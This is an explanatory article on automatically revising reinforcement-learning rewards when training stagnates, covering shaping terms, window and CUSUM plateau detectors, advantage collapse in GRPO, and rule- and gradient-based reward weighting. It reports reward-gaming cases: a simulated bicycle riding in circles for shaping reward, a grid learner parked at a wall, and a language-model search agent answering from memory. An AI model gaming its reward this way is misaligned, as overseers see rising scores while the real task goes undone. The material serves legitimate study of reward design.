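# Automatically revising reward functions during reinforcement learning when training stagnates

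## Rewards, training runs and what it means to revise a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the learner or agent, by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores what it did, and adjusts itself to score higher. That number is the reward, and somebody has to write the rule that produces it. A badly written rule can leave the learner stuck. It may never find the behaviour that is rewarded, or it may find a way of collecting reward that has little to do with the job. Traditionally, a person looks at the training curves, decides that something is wrong, edits the rule and trains again. Researchers in robotics, games and language-model training have automated parts of this work by having a supervising process (a supervisor, for short) monitor the training run and change the reward when learning stalls or goes wrong. The supervisor may be a simple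 rule, an optimiser or a language model.

### A key, a door and a goal

In a simple example, a wall divides a small grid of squares in two. The learner and a key are on one side, the goal square is on the other, and the wall's only door is locked. The state is everything that affects what can happen next, which here means the square the learner occupies, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. An action is a single move, such as stepping north or picking up the key. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, usually by giving each action a probability. In most current systems a neural network computes those probabilities, and training changes the network's parameters.

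Suppose the task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The return is the total reward from some point onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, writes it as R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Shorter routes to the goal therefore have higher returns. With γ at 0.99, a learner that reaches the goal on its 20th step has a return of about 0.83, and one that takes 40 steps has about 0.68. The value function V(s) is the average return the learner can expect from state s if it keeps to its policy. The value may be high for a learner standing in the open doorway. At the start of training it is close to zero nearly everywhere, because a learner moving at random seldom fetches the key, unlocks the door and crosses the room in that order.

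Some algorithms also keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) that they sample repeatedly for learning. Each entry normally holds the reward computed when the transition was recorded. This becomes a problem if the reward function changes, because the algorithm then continues to learn from outdated rewards.

One widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an estimate of V alongside the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses this estimate to compute each action's advantage, which is how much better things went than V predicted. Over one step the advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward and s′ the next state; PPO usually combines these differences over several steps. If V is 0.10 beside the key and 0.30 with the key in hand, and γ is 0.99, picking up the key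 has an advantage of 0.99 × 0.30 − 0.10, or about 0.2, even though it earns no reward, so PPO makes that action more likely. To limit each update, PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction of its old value, such as 20%.

Language models are often trained without a value function. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples several answers to the same question and compares them. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. This saves memory and computation, because a separate value network is typically as large as the language model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a recent application to mathematics, uses a rule-based checker to supply the reward. If such a checker gives 1 for a right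 answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two answers out of eight are right, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Because GRPO relies on comparing answers to the same prompt, it often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO does, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

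### Sparse rewards, shaping terms and the bicycle

A reward given only at the goal is sparse. It is hard to misinterpret, since receiving it always means success. But it gives the learner no direction until the learner reaches the goal by accident, and in a large enough grid that may take longer than anyone is willing to train.

The designer can therefore add shaping terms, such as 0.1 for picking up the key, 0.1 for opening the door, and a little for every step that brings the learner closer to the goal. The training reward, which includes these terms, is the number the learner tries to increase. The task criterion is what the designer cares about, here the share of episodes that end on the goal square. Shaping terms can let the learner increase the training reward without improving on the task criterion. *Keeping Your Distance* notes that rewards for closeness to a goal often fail because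 they expose the learner to local optima. In the grid, a learner that earns more reward the closer it is to the goal will walk up to the wall and stay there, because going back for the key means giving up reward.

The best-known case involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a target. In their first experiments, described in a passage that Klassen quotes, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point, because it gained reward on the half of each circle where it drove towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

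Klassen illustrates the problem with a numerical example. Suppose each step gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 100, with no discounting, and we add a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives -1, so going back and forth earns 1 per pair of steps, and the total eventually exceeds 100. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs in shaping to terms that are not potential-based, where a potential-based term equals the discounted change in a score assigned to each state.

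Riding a bicycle is no longer very difficult for reinforcement learning. In *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a simulated agent followed a benchmark path with a mean error of at most 9 centimetres at speeds from 2 to 7 metres per second, and the physical robot in *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does front flips. The circling bicycle is still a useful example because its training reward would have risen while it rarely reached the goal, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the run was going well.

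### The revision loop

Automating the person who notices the circles takes four parts.

- The monitor records measurements during training. In the grid these might be the success rate over the last 500 episodes and how often the learner picks up the key.
- The trigger is a condition on those measurements that starts a revision, for example a success rate that has risen by less than one percentage point over the last 200,000 steps.
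- The reviser proposes a new reward. It might double a weight, or write a new term that pays for opening the door.
- The adoption rule decides whether and how the new reward takes effect. The simplest version accepts every proposal at once. A more careful one trains a copy of the learner for a while under the proposed reward and keeps the change only if the task criterion improves; such a test is a validation gate.

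*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review published in August, offers the closest thing in the literature to a general scheme of this kind. The framework has two loops. In one, the learner trains on R + F, the task reward plus a shaping term. In the other, an update rule, U, adjusts the parameters of F using information gathered during training. U combines the trigger, reviser and adoption rule. This is fine for a theory of shaping, but it hides where practical systems differ most. Two systems with the same reviser can behave very differently if one revises the reward every thousand steps and the other only after a plateau.

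A reward can be revised within a training run or between runs. In a within-run revision, the same learner continues under the new reward and keeps its policy, value function and any replay buffer. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) argues for this approach in robot navigation. Hand-tuned auxiliary rewards tend to suit one phase of training, so it adapts them throughout. In a between-run revision, training stops, the reward changes, and a new run begins. The new learner has no outdated value estimates to unlearn, but it has to learn everything again. A warm start is a compromise in which the new run begins from the old run's parameters.

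### What counts as a revision

Strictly defined, a revision changes the rule that turns a transition or an answer into training reward, after training has begun and in response to something observed during training. To test whether a change qualifies, one can score the same recorded transition under the rule before and after the change. The change is a revision if the two scores can differ and the difference traces back to information from training.

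The test excludes some rewards that only appear to change. Suppose the learner gets a small reward for approaching the key while its hands are empty, and for approaching the door once it holds the key. The rewarded behavior changes partway through every episode, but the rule stays the same because holding the key is part of the state. Bahrpeyma makes the same distinction between revising a rule's parameters and evaluating a fixed rule on a changing input, and so classifies several apparently dynamic methods as fixed shaping.

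A schedule set in advance is harder to classify. If the weight on the shaping terms falls from 1 to 0 over the first million steps, the same transition earns less at step 900,000 than at step 100, but nothing that happened in training influenced the change. Bahrpeyma is not quite consistent on this point. He formally defines a shaping function fixed in advance from prior knowledge as static, but then says that the definition applies directly to scheduled annealing, and he lists plain training progress among the information that may drive an update. On the stricter reading, a schedule is not a revision, because it responds only to the step count. Either way, the learner has to cope with a non-stationary reward, one whose rule changes while the learner is adapting.

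Exploration bonuses that fade barely pass the test. A typical bonus pays 1 divided by the square root of the number of visits to a state, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The visit count is information from training, and it changes what a transition earns. Bahrpeyma includes such bonuses but concedes that they fit the definition without being good examples of it. If the visit counts are treated as part of the state, the reward rule is fixed and the bonuses no longer qualify. Either way, nothing in the mechanism detects whether learning has stalled, so the bonus shrinks just as steadily in a run that is going well.

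Starting a new run with a new reward counts as revising the reward if results from the earlier run prompted the change. If a researcher planned both rewards before the first run, the two runs are an experiment with two conditions, not a revision.

Changing the task is different from revising the reward for the same task. A curriculum might put the key next to the door at first and move it further away as the learner improves. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* trained its bicycle agent with a curriculum, which widened the range of speeds and paths the agent could handle. A curriculum changes the situations the learner meets, but a given transition can earn the same reward as before. If the designer decides that the learner should now reach a different room, the task criterion has changed, and success under the new reward doesn't show whether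 the learner can solve the old problem.

A last case comes from PPO, one of the field's standard algorithms. In 2017, as an alternative to limiting probability ratios, Schulman and colleagues tried a penalty on how far each update moves the policy, with a weight that adjusts automatically. The weight halved if the policy moved less than two-thirds of the target distance and doubled if it moved more than one and a half times the target. This helped only a little. Its best average score on seven simulated robotics tasks was 0.74, against 0.72 for the best fixed weight and 0.82 for the ratio limit. The method has a monitor, a trigger and a reviser, but it does not revise the reward, because the penalty is part of the formula for updating the policy and no transition's reward changes. The same halving and doubling would count as a revision if a penalty of this kind were subtracted from the reward.

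### Four relations to the task reward

Bahrpeyma sorts methods into four classes, shown in the grid, by what they do to the task reward. A method's class determines which mathematical guarantees it can have.

Additive methods keep the reward of 1 at the goal and add a changing shaping term. Bahrpeyma counts only these methods as dynamic reward shaping proper, and the standard proofs that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged apply directly only to them.

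Replacement methods remove the original reward and train on a substitute, such as a reward model (a network that predicts human judgements) or a program that a language model wrote. Nothing guarantees that the substitute preserves the original reward, so researchers have to check this with a separate measure, such as success on held-out trials or fresh human ratings.

Redistribution moves the existing reward to different points in the episode. For example, the agent could receive 0.2 at the key, 0.3 at the door and 0.5 at the goal, so that a successful episode still totals 1 before discounting. Bahrpeyma puts relabelling in the same class. Relabelling stores an episode that ended at the door in the replay buffer as though the door had been the goal, and it does not necessarily preserve the original total.

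The remaining class is guidance that leaves the reward unchanged and alters something else, such as the choice of actions, the gradient or the sequence of tasks. Examples are the curriculum and PPO's self-adjusting penalty. These methods are often alternatives to reward revision for fixing the same stalled run.

### How often a stall is the cause

Many methods described as adaptive rewards change the reward between runs, on a schedule, or continuously with the learner's experience. Fewer hold the reward steady until a measurement indicates that learning has stopped. Bahrpeyma counts 21 additive methods after setting aside fixed rules and unverified claims. In 13 of them, the learner's accumulated experience, such as visit counts or value estimates, drives the change automatically. In six, measured task performance drives it, but usually through steady adjustment towards better results, with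 no test for a plateau. The review covers a hand-assembled selection of methods, so these proportions are only a rough guide.

Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward programs, is an example of revising rewards between training runs. It generates candidate rewards, trains policies on them, shows the results to the language model and asks for better candidates. Each new round starts when the previous one finishes, whether or not training stalled.

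The closest match to a stagnation trigger in Bahrpeyma's survey is a 2025 method by Kwon and colleagues for tasks written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order. After each fixed block of episodes, the method checks the success rate and, if it is below a threshold, updates the reward function to reflect the progress the learner can make. This checks how high the success rate is, not whether it has stopped improving. With a 20% threshold, the method would update the reward for a learner that had climbed from 5% to 15% success in the last block, but not for one stuck at 25%.

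## What counts as stagnation and how it is detected

The simplest way for a supervisor to detect stagnation is a window test. It takes the mean of the task criterion over the last W evaluations, subtracts the mean over the W evaluations before those, and reports a plateau if the difference is below a threshold δ.

Someone has to choose W and δ, and that choice determines what counts as stagnation. Suppose a learner gains one percentage point per evaluation and δ is 0.05. If W is 2, the two windows differ by 0.02 and the test reports a plateau, but if W is 10, they differ by 0.10 and it does not.

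### How far to trust the window test

Suppose each evaluation in the grid consists of 100 test episodes, W is 4 and δ is 0.05. The learner's success rate averages 0.415 over four evaluations and 0.430 over the next four. The gain of 0.015 is below δ, so this counts as a plateau under the test.

But each average comes from only 400 episodes that either succeed or fail, so its standard error is about 0.025, and the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.035. If the true success rate had risen by 0.05, the measured gain would be 0.015 or less about one time in six. It would fall below the threshold δ half the time, because δ equals the true gain. If δ were lowered to 0.025, the test would still miss a true gain of 0.05 about 24% of the time, and it would pass a learner that isn't improving just as often. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.01 takes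 nearly 5,000 episodes per window, which is practical in a small grid but not on most physical robots.

The supervisor runs the test repeatedly throughout training, which makes a false alarm more likely. Ten independent tests, each with a 24% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one 94% of the time.

Fast simulation makes much larger windows practical. *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026) used a window test to decide when a simulated four-legged robot should switch between walking, wiggling and bobbing. It compared average returns over two consecutive windows of 50,000 episodes each and switched if they differed by no more than 5%. The test was off for the first 250 million steps of each phase, and no phase ran past 1.5 billion steps. The rule also required an average return of at least 500, which makes sense for moving on from a skill the robot has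 learned. A supervisor that revises rewards needs the opposite condition, because it should detect runs that are stuck at low returns.

A delay before testing can also accidentally disable the test. The plateau rule in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) needs more than 1,000 trial episodes, but the default trial has 500.

Plateaus are much easier to find after a run than during it. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits a smooth curve to the whole accuracy record and looks for the earliest point where the curve is locally flat and the best later value is only slightly higher. The second condition is the important one, but a supervisor cannot check it during the run because it depends on later values.

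### Smoothing and the CUSUM detector

A moving average reduces noise but adds delay. A single 100-episode evaluation has a standard error of about 0.05. Averaging the last ten evaluations reduces this to 0.016, but the average lags a steady trend by four and a half evaluations. Averages of the training reward have the same problem. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that noise in reward signals can make detectors unstable and late.

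The cumulative sum detector, or CUSUM, dates from the 1950s and comes from industrial quality control. It keeps a running total of the evidence that something has changed. Contrary evidence lowers the total, but never below zero. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the rule as

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ), with C₀ = 0,

where ℓₙ is the logarithm of how much likelier the latest observation is after the change than before it. The detector raises an alarm when C reaches a threshold b.

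Their example is a stream of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 at sample 500. The shift is too small to see in a plot. With b at 2, CUSUM detected it 60 samples later. With b at 1, it would have reacted faster but also raised a false alarm at sample 112. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. For normally distributed noise, making false alarms ten times rarer adds roughly 5 samples to the delay if the shift is one standard deviation, and about 460 if it is a tenth of one.

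In reinforcement learning, *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) applies CUSUM to the average reward. The algorithm estimates a baseline, watches for a shift that would mean the environment has changed, and then starts learning again. A plateau is a slightly different target, because a healthy learner's baseline is a rising score, so the quantity to watch is the gain g from one evaluation to the next. Suppose a healthy gain is 0.02 and a stalled one is 0. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends an allowance of half the shift one wants to detect, here 0.01. The rule becomes

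Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + 0.01 − gₙ).

Each healthy gain lowers C by 0.01 and each flat evaluation raises it by 0.01. Without noise, an alarm threshold of 0.05 would detect a stall after five flat evaluations. But with 100 episodes per evaluation, the gain has a standard error of 0.07, and a healthy learner would set off the alarm at the first comparison about one time in five. Raising the threshold to 0.20 nearly eliminates these single-step alarms, but detecting a stall then takes about 20 flat evaluations. Neighbouring gains share an evaluation, so they are not independent, and the textbook false-alarm rates do not apply exactly.

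Comparing two versions of a learner on the same test items removes some of the noise. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, did this for systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites prompts or written instructions and keeps a rewrite only if it scores higher. A flat score in such a system may only mean that it has rejected the last few proposals. Their detector instead gives each item a score X, which is +1 if the proposed version fixes the item, −1 if it breaks it and 0 otherwise. For each item, it multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by 1 + λ(ε − X), where ε is the smallest average gain worth having (0.01 in most experiments) and λ sets how strongly each item counts. With λ at 0.2 and ε at 0.01, a broken item multiplies the total by 1.202, a fixed one by 0.802 and an unchanged one by 1.002. The detector starts a new total every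 round, so that early successes cannot hide a later stall, and stops the system when any total reaches 20.

On a question-answering benchmark, the detector stopped at round 4 of 40 and saved 91.6% of the tokens. The version it returned scored 82.43% on unseen questions, against 82.00% for the full run. The guarantee is weaker than that result suggests, because it only ensures that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 rounds while worthwhile gains continue, so one could still occur within a 40-round budget. Yin and colleagues also assume that gains stay small once they have become small. The same paired comparison could be used in reinforcement learning by testing old and new policies from the same starting positions, but that assumption is harder to defend there.

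### Seven reasons for one flat curve

Even a perfect detector shows only that the task criterion has stopped improving, not why. The table lists the usual causes, the measurements that help distinguish them, and whether a new reward could help with each.

| Cause | What else the supervisor would see | Can a new reward help? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward never reached | No successes at all; training reward stuck at its minimum | Yes, if it pays for steps the learner already takes by accident |
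| Local optimum | Training reward high or rising while the task criterion is flat | Yes, by changing the term that pays for the wrong behaviour |
| Saturation | Nearly all outputs score high and alike | Yes, if real differences in quality remain; no, if the task is solved |
| Lost capacity to learn | A fresh network improves under the same reward and the old one does not | Seldom; the network itself needs repair or a reset |
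| Task beyond the learner | Partial credit rises a little and levels off; full success stays at zero | Seldom; an easier task or a larger model is more promising |
| A limit outside the reward | Episodes end before the learner can finish | No; somebody has to lift the limit |
| Noise | The gain is within its margin of error | No; run more evaluations |

In the grid, a learner that never finds the goal and one that stands against the wall collecting closeness reward both have a success rate of zero. The first needs more reward along the way and the second needs less closeness reward, so a supervisor cannot tell from the success rate alone which change to make.

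Training can stagnate because of limits outside the reward, which are easy to overlook. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book-length account of training runs that went wrong, describes two failures that looked much the same on the reward curve. In one, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model. In the other, a model was learning Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and a cap of 256 tokens (word fragments) cut off every answer before it was complete. With a cap of 1,024, only about 3% of answers were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. A supervisor that could edit only reward terms might never have fixed the Countdown run, because it could not have raised the cap.

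### When every answer scores alike

GRPO has its own form of stagnation, which researchers call advantage collapse. When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero, so the group contributes nothing to the gradient.

How often a group of answers is unanimous depends on the question's difficulty. If a model answers correctly with probability p, eight answers are all correct or all wrong with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 85% when p is 0.02. A model that improves on easy questions while still failing hard ones therefore loses signal on both.

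He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, measured advantage collapse on mathematics problems. Their Advantage Collapse Rate is the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation of practically zero. Under ordinary GRPO, it averaged between 28% and 45% across models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all right. By contrast, in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trained models to operate phone apps, the worst collapse came in groups where nearly every attempt succeeded. RACE rewrites scoring rubrics when it detects this kind of saturation.

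The collapse rate takes almost no extra computation and gives an early warning. Across 245 training set-ups, its average over the first 100 steps accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. But the set-ups differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, and a small model on hard problems will have more unanimous groups and a lower final score even if the collapse itself does no harm. The correlation is good enough to spot a bad configuration, but it doesn't show how much removing the collapse would improve accuracy.

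To test that, He and colleagues built a remedy called AVSPO. When the collapse rate exceeds a threshold, AVSPO adds invented reward values to each unanimous group before computing the mean and standard deviation. For example, adding one reward of 0.1 to a group of eight wrong answers raises the mean above zero and gives each answer an advantage of about −0.35, so training makes all eight less likely. Adding a reward of 0.5 to a group of eight right answers gives each an advantage of about +0.35. The model still doesn't learn which wrong answer was closest, because all eight get the same advantage.

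They compared AVSPO with two ways of discarding unanimous groups, using a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Accuracy on MATH problems | Cost of generating answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 65.0% | 1.0× |
| Drop unanimous groups | 67.1% | 1.0× |
| Drop them and sample replacements (DAPO) | 68.3% | 1.8× |
| AVSPO | 74.1% | 1.0× |

AVSPO's advantage over GRPO is large, but GRPO was a weak baseline here. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model had a listed score of 86.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It scored 65.3% after GRPO and 69.7% after AVSPO. Either training damaged a skill the model already had, or the evaluation did not suit the trained models. In both cases, the gains may be smaller in a better set-up.

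AVSPO has a monitor and a trigger but, strictly speaking, does not revise the reward. A wrong answer earns 0 before and after the intervention, and only its advantage changes. Partial credit, by contrast, gives two wrong answers different rewards, which trains the model to prefer one over the other.

### A search agent that levelled off

A second case from Verma shows how hard it is to attribute a plateau to one cause. A 4-billion-parameter language model answered questions by calling a search tool and was rewarded only for a correct final answer. Its accuracy rose and then levelled off near step 2,000, below that of a published agent with 3 billion parameters.

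According to Verma, the reward graded only the answer, so the model had no reason to search again after a poor result and could earn full reward by answering from memory. The reward was also nearly all-or-nothing, so in many groups every attempt received the same reward. Replacing exact correctness with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, kept rewards varied within groups. Together with changes to how the algorithm normalised rewards and sampled groups, this raised the plateau somewhat. The model still often answered from memory, since better guesses also raise F1.

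Some of the largest gains came from changes other than those to the reward function. The agent had too few turns to complete questions that needed two or three searches, and raising the limit to four turns increased accuracy on those questions by about 15 percentage points. Verma also rewrote the search tool description that the model reads, then resumed training from step 2,000 to step 2,650. Validation accuracy rose strongly while the training score hardly moved. The new wording may not explain all of that rise, because the model also trained for 650 more steps. In a separate comparison without any training, better wording added only about one point.

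These runs come from one practitioner and don't cleanly separate the causes of the plateau. But an automatic supervisor would have correctly detected the stall, plausibly attributed it to the reward, and measured a modest improvement after revising the reward. It would have had no evidence that the turn limit was also a cause.

### Plateaus that end in a jump

Sometimes the right response to a flat curve is to wait. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a browser game about building factories that sort robots. The model had to write a small program in an unfamiliar language, and test cases checked it. Before training, the model failed every puzzle in the chosen family, even with 128 attempts at each.

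GRPO made no progress with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, because every reward in every group was 0. The researchers then rewarded the share of tests passed, which gave the model a signal it could improve on. This partial-credit reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing all its tests, and the researchers then returned to the all-or-nothing reward. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply and ended close to 100%.

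A window test on full passes with a threshold of 0.05 would have flagged a plateau at step 100 and throughout the next 450 steps. Changing the reward at step 100 was right, but changing it again during those 450 steps would probably have been a mistake, particularly if the supervisor had gone back to partial credit, which had already stopped helping.

The two stretches differ in whether GRPO had any successes to learn from. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 programs. If 0.5% of them pass every test, each step has about four successes, nearly all in groups that otherwise failed, and GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage. Before the warm-up, no programs passed. By counting groups with mixed results, a supervisor could detect that the learner was still getting a usable signal even though its success rate was flat.

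Verma nearly stopped a run on competition mathematics because 70% of its steps showed zero reward and zero loss. He had already written the order to stop it when he found that the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps. In another run, validation accuracy rose from 1.2% to 5.0% in ten steps, a gain of 3.8 points that would have failed a five-point threshold. It then rose to 29.7% in the next ten steps.

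Neither mixed groups nor waiting guarantees a jump. On a harder family of the same puzzles, Sun and colleagues found that partial credit rose modestly and levelled off while full passes stayed at zero throughout. In the family that did improve, two methods besides a new reward also made the jump come earlier. Mixing the model's earlier successes back into training slowed convergence after the jump, and showing the model its failed tests during generation made training less stable.

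Nobody could have known at step 200 that the jump was about 350 steps away. A supervisor with spare computing power can avoid choosing between continuing and revising by putting the revised reward through a validation gate while the original run continues, but the comparison has to run long enough. In a 100-step trial here, the original's success rate would have stayed flat, and any revision that raised the rate by a few points would have looked better than the reward that eventually worked.

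## Adjusting rewards by rule, by gradient and by selection

Many revisers compute the new reward without a language model. They usually start from a prewritten list of reward terms and change the weights by a fixed rule, by following a gradient, or by training several learners under different rewards and favouring the ones that do best.

The weights can matter a good deal. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) trained agents to operate phone apps, using a shaping term that rewarded intermediate milestones. With the term's starting weight at 0, the agents completed 39.7% of tasks on the AndroidWorld benchmark. Success peaked at 44.0% with a starting weight of 0.3 and was lower at 0.9, probably because the milestones had begun to outweigh the task itself. Success stayed high between 0.3 and 0.75, so a reviser would only have needed to find that range here.

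### Schedules and threshold rules

A schedule adjusts rewards based only on the step count. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) raised the weight of every penalty linearly from zero while simulated robots learned to walk. This gives a robot time to find a gait before jerky movements and high torques are penalized heavily. *ICPO* (2025) gives language models an extra reward based on their own answer probabilities. The weight of that reward rises until 40% of the way through training and then falls linearly. The timing is based on how the randomness of a model's answers usually declines under GRPO, regardless of whether it has declined in the current run.

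Threshold rules monitor performance. *OmniH2O* (2024), which trained humanoid robots to follow human movements, multiplies all negative rewards by a shared factor s and adjusts it as follows:

- if the average episode lasts fewer than 40 steps, multiply s by 0.9999;
- if it lasts more than 120 steps, multiply s by 1.0001;
- otherwise leave s alone.

Short episodes suggest that the robot is failing early, so the rule eases the penalties until the robot performs better. The adjustment is slow, taking about 6,900 updates to halve s. *GeCCo* (2025) instead ties the penalties on a legged robot to a curriculum level. The level rises when the robot completes at least 10 stages in an episode and falls when it completes fewer than 5, and the penalties grow with the level. The terrain gets harder at the same time, so a drop in performance could come from either change.

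Language-model training uses similar rules to shorten answers. A fixed penalty on length can be too weak to have any effect, or so strong that the model gives short wrong answers. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) therefore raises the penalty's weight λ when accuracy is above a reference level and lowers it when accuracy is below. In its simplest form, such an update is

λ ← λ + η(accuracy − reference),

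where η sets the speed. With a reference of 0.60 and η at 0.1, an accuracy of 0.65 raises λ by 0.005 and an accuracy of 0.50 lowers it by 0.01. The model's accuracy before any shortening can serve as the reference, which avoids running a second model during training. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) switches the penalty off entirely below an accuracy threshold and strengthens it as accuracy rises above the threshold. *AALC* (2025) replaces the switch with a smooth transition as validation accuracy approaches a target that itself follows a schedule.

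Another kind of rule moves weight towards whatever is lagging. *JudgePanel* (2026) trains a model to judge answers, using a reward with four components. Once a component saturates, its share of the reward is wasted. Every few steps, the method computes a target weight for each component from the gap between its score and a target score, then moves the current weight part of the way there. If each update covers 10% of the distance, a weight of 0.25 with a target of 0.45 would move to 0.27. These adaptive weights did better than fixed ones. *MetaRubric* (2026) adjusts the weights of written scoring criteria in a similar way. It pools criteria that play the same role, because failures on any single criterion are too rare to measure reliably, and multiplies each group's weight by exp(τ). Groups with more failures than average get a higher τ. The average τ stays at zero to avoid inflating the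 overall reward.

Giving more weight to the component that lags furthest behind can backfire. If every answer fails on a component, its gap is large but its scores do not vary, so the learner can learn nothing from it. A rule based on the gap could still keep adding weight to that component.

All of these rules take little compute. They need a preset list of terms and, except for schedules, a performance measure. But someone has to know in advance which way each weight should move and where to set the thresholds.

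### Following the gradient of the task return

Gradient methods work out the direction from the training data. They estimate how a small change in the reward would have changed the learner's return on the task itself. Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the parameters of an added reward F. There are two nested problems:

- Outer: choose φ to maximise J(θ\*(φ)), where J(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] is the expected task return.
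- Inner: θ\*(φ) is the θ that maximises E[Σₜ γᵗ(rₜ + F_φ(sₜ, aₜ))], the expected return on the shaped reward.

Solving the inner problem exactly would take a full training run for every φ. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) replaces the full run with a single policy update. Its F is a neural network's output multiplied by a fixed scale. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses the same shortcut for a designer-supplied shaping term f. It sets F = z_φ(s, a)·f(s, a), where the learned weight z can differ between states.

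1. Update the policy on the shaped reward. Let G̃ₜ be the discounted sum of r + F from time t onwards. With learning rate α, the new parameters are θ′ = θ + α Σₜ G̃ₜ ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ).
2. Differentiate θ′ with respect to φ. The old parameters and the task rewards count as constants, so only F is left: ∇_φθ′ = α Σₜ ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) Σᵢ≥ₜ γⁱ⁻ᵗ ∇_φF_φ(sᵢ, aᵢ).
3. Apply the chain rule: ∇_φJ(θ′) = ∇_θ′J(θ′) · ∇_φθ′.
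4. Update the reward: φ ← φ + β ∇_φJ(θ′), where β is a second learning rate. Then return to step 1.

The result is easiest to read when F is one term with one weight, F = w·f. The sum in step 2 is then the policy gradient for f alone, which we can call ∇J_f, and the outer gradient becomes

dJ/dw = α ∇J(θ′) · ∇J_f(θ).

A shaping term's weight rises if the term pushes the policy in a direction that also improves the task return. Suppose the policy has two parameters and the task gradient is (0.3, 0.1). A shaping term with gradient (0.2, −0.1) gains weight because its dot product with the task gradient is 0.05. If its gradient were (−0.2, 0.1), the dot product would be −0.05 and the term would lose weight.

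This method can fix a stall only if the task returns vary at least a little. At a local optimum of the shaped reward, the two gradients cancel, so ∇J = −w∇J_f. Substituting this into the formula gives dJ/dw = −αw|∇J_f|², so the method shrinks the weight of the term that is holding the learner back. But the learner that stands against the wall in the grid never reaches the goal. All its task returns are zero, so its estimated task gradient is also zero and the closeness weight doesn't change.

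The published tests mostly meet that condition. Zheng and colleagues ran their method on 15 Atari games for 50 million steps each, using the change in game score as the task reward. It improved on the plain learner in all 15 games, by more than 10% in nine of them. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because they plotted its best result from a search over two extra settings while the plain learner used its defaults. They also tested the method, without tuning it for individual tasks, on five simulated robots that received the task reward only every 20 steps. It helped on four and hurt on one, a four-legged robot called Ant.

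To avoid collecting a second batch of episodes for every update, Zheng and colleagues estimated the task gradient at θ′ from episodes that the old policy had already generated. They corrected for the mismatch between the old and updated policies by dividing by the old policy's action probabilities.

Hu and colleagues tested a wrong shaping term in a simulated task where a cart balances a pole for up to 200 steps. They penalised the learner by 0.1 whenever the pole moved closer to upright. Learners that added this term directly to the task reward did badly throughout. Two versions of the gradient method learned negative weights, which turned the penalty into a bonus, and balanced the pole for about 180 steps, close to PPO's result without shaping. With a helpful term, the same two versions raised the average weight from 1.0 to 1.5 and 1.8.

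The state-dependent weights did better than a single learned weight only when the term was helpful with the pole leaning one way and harmful with it leaning the other. When the term was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, the single weight did better.

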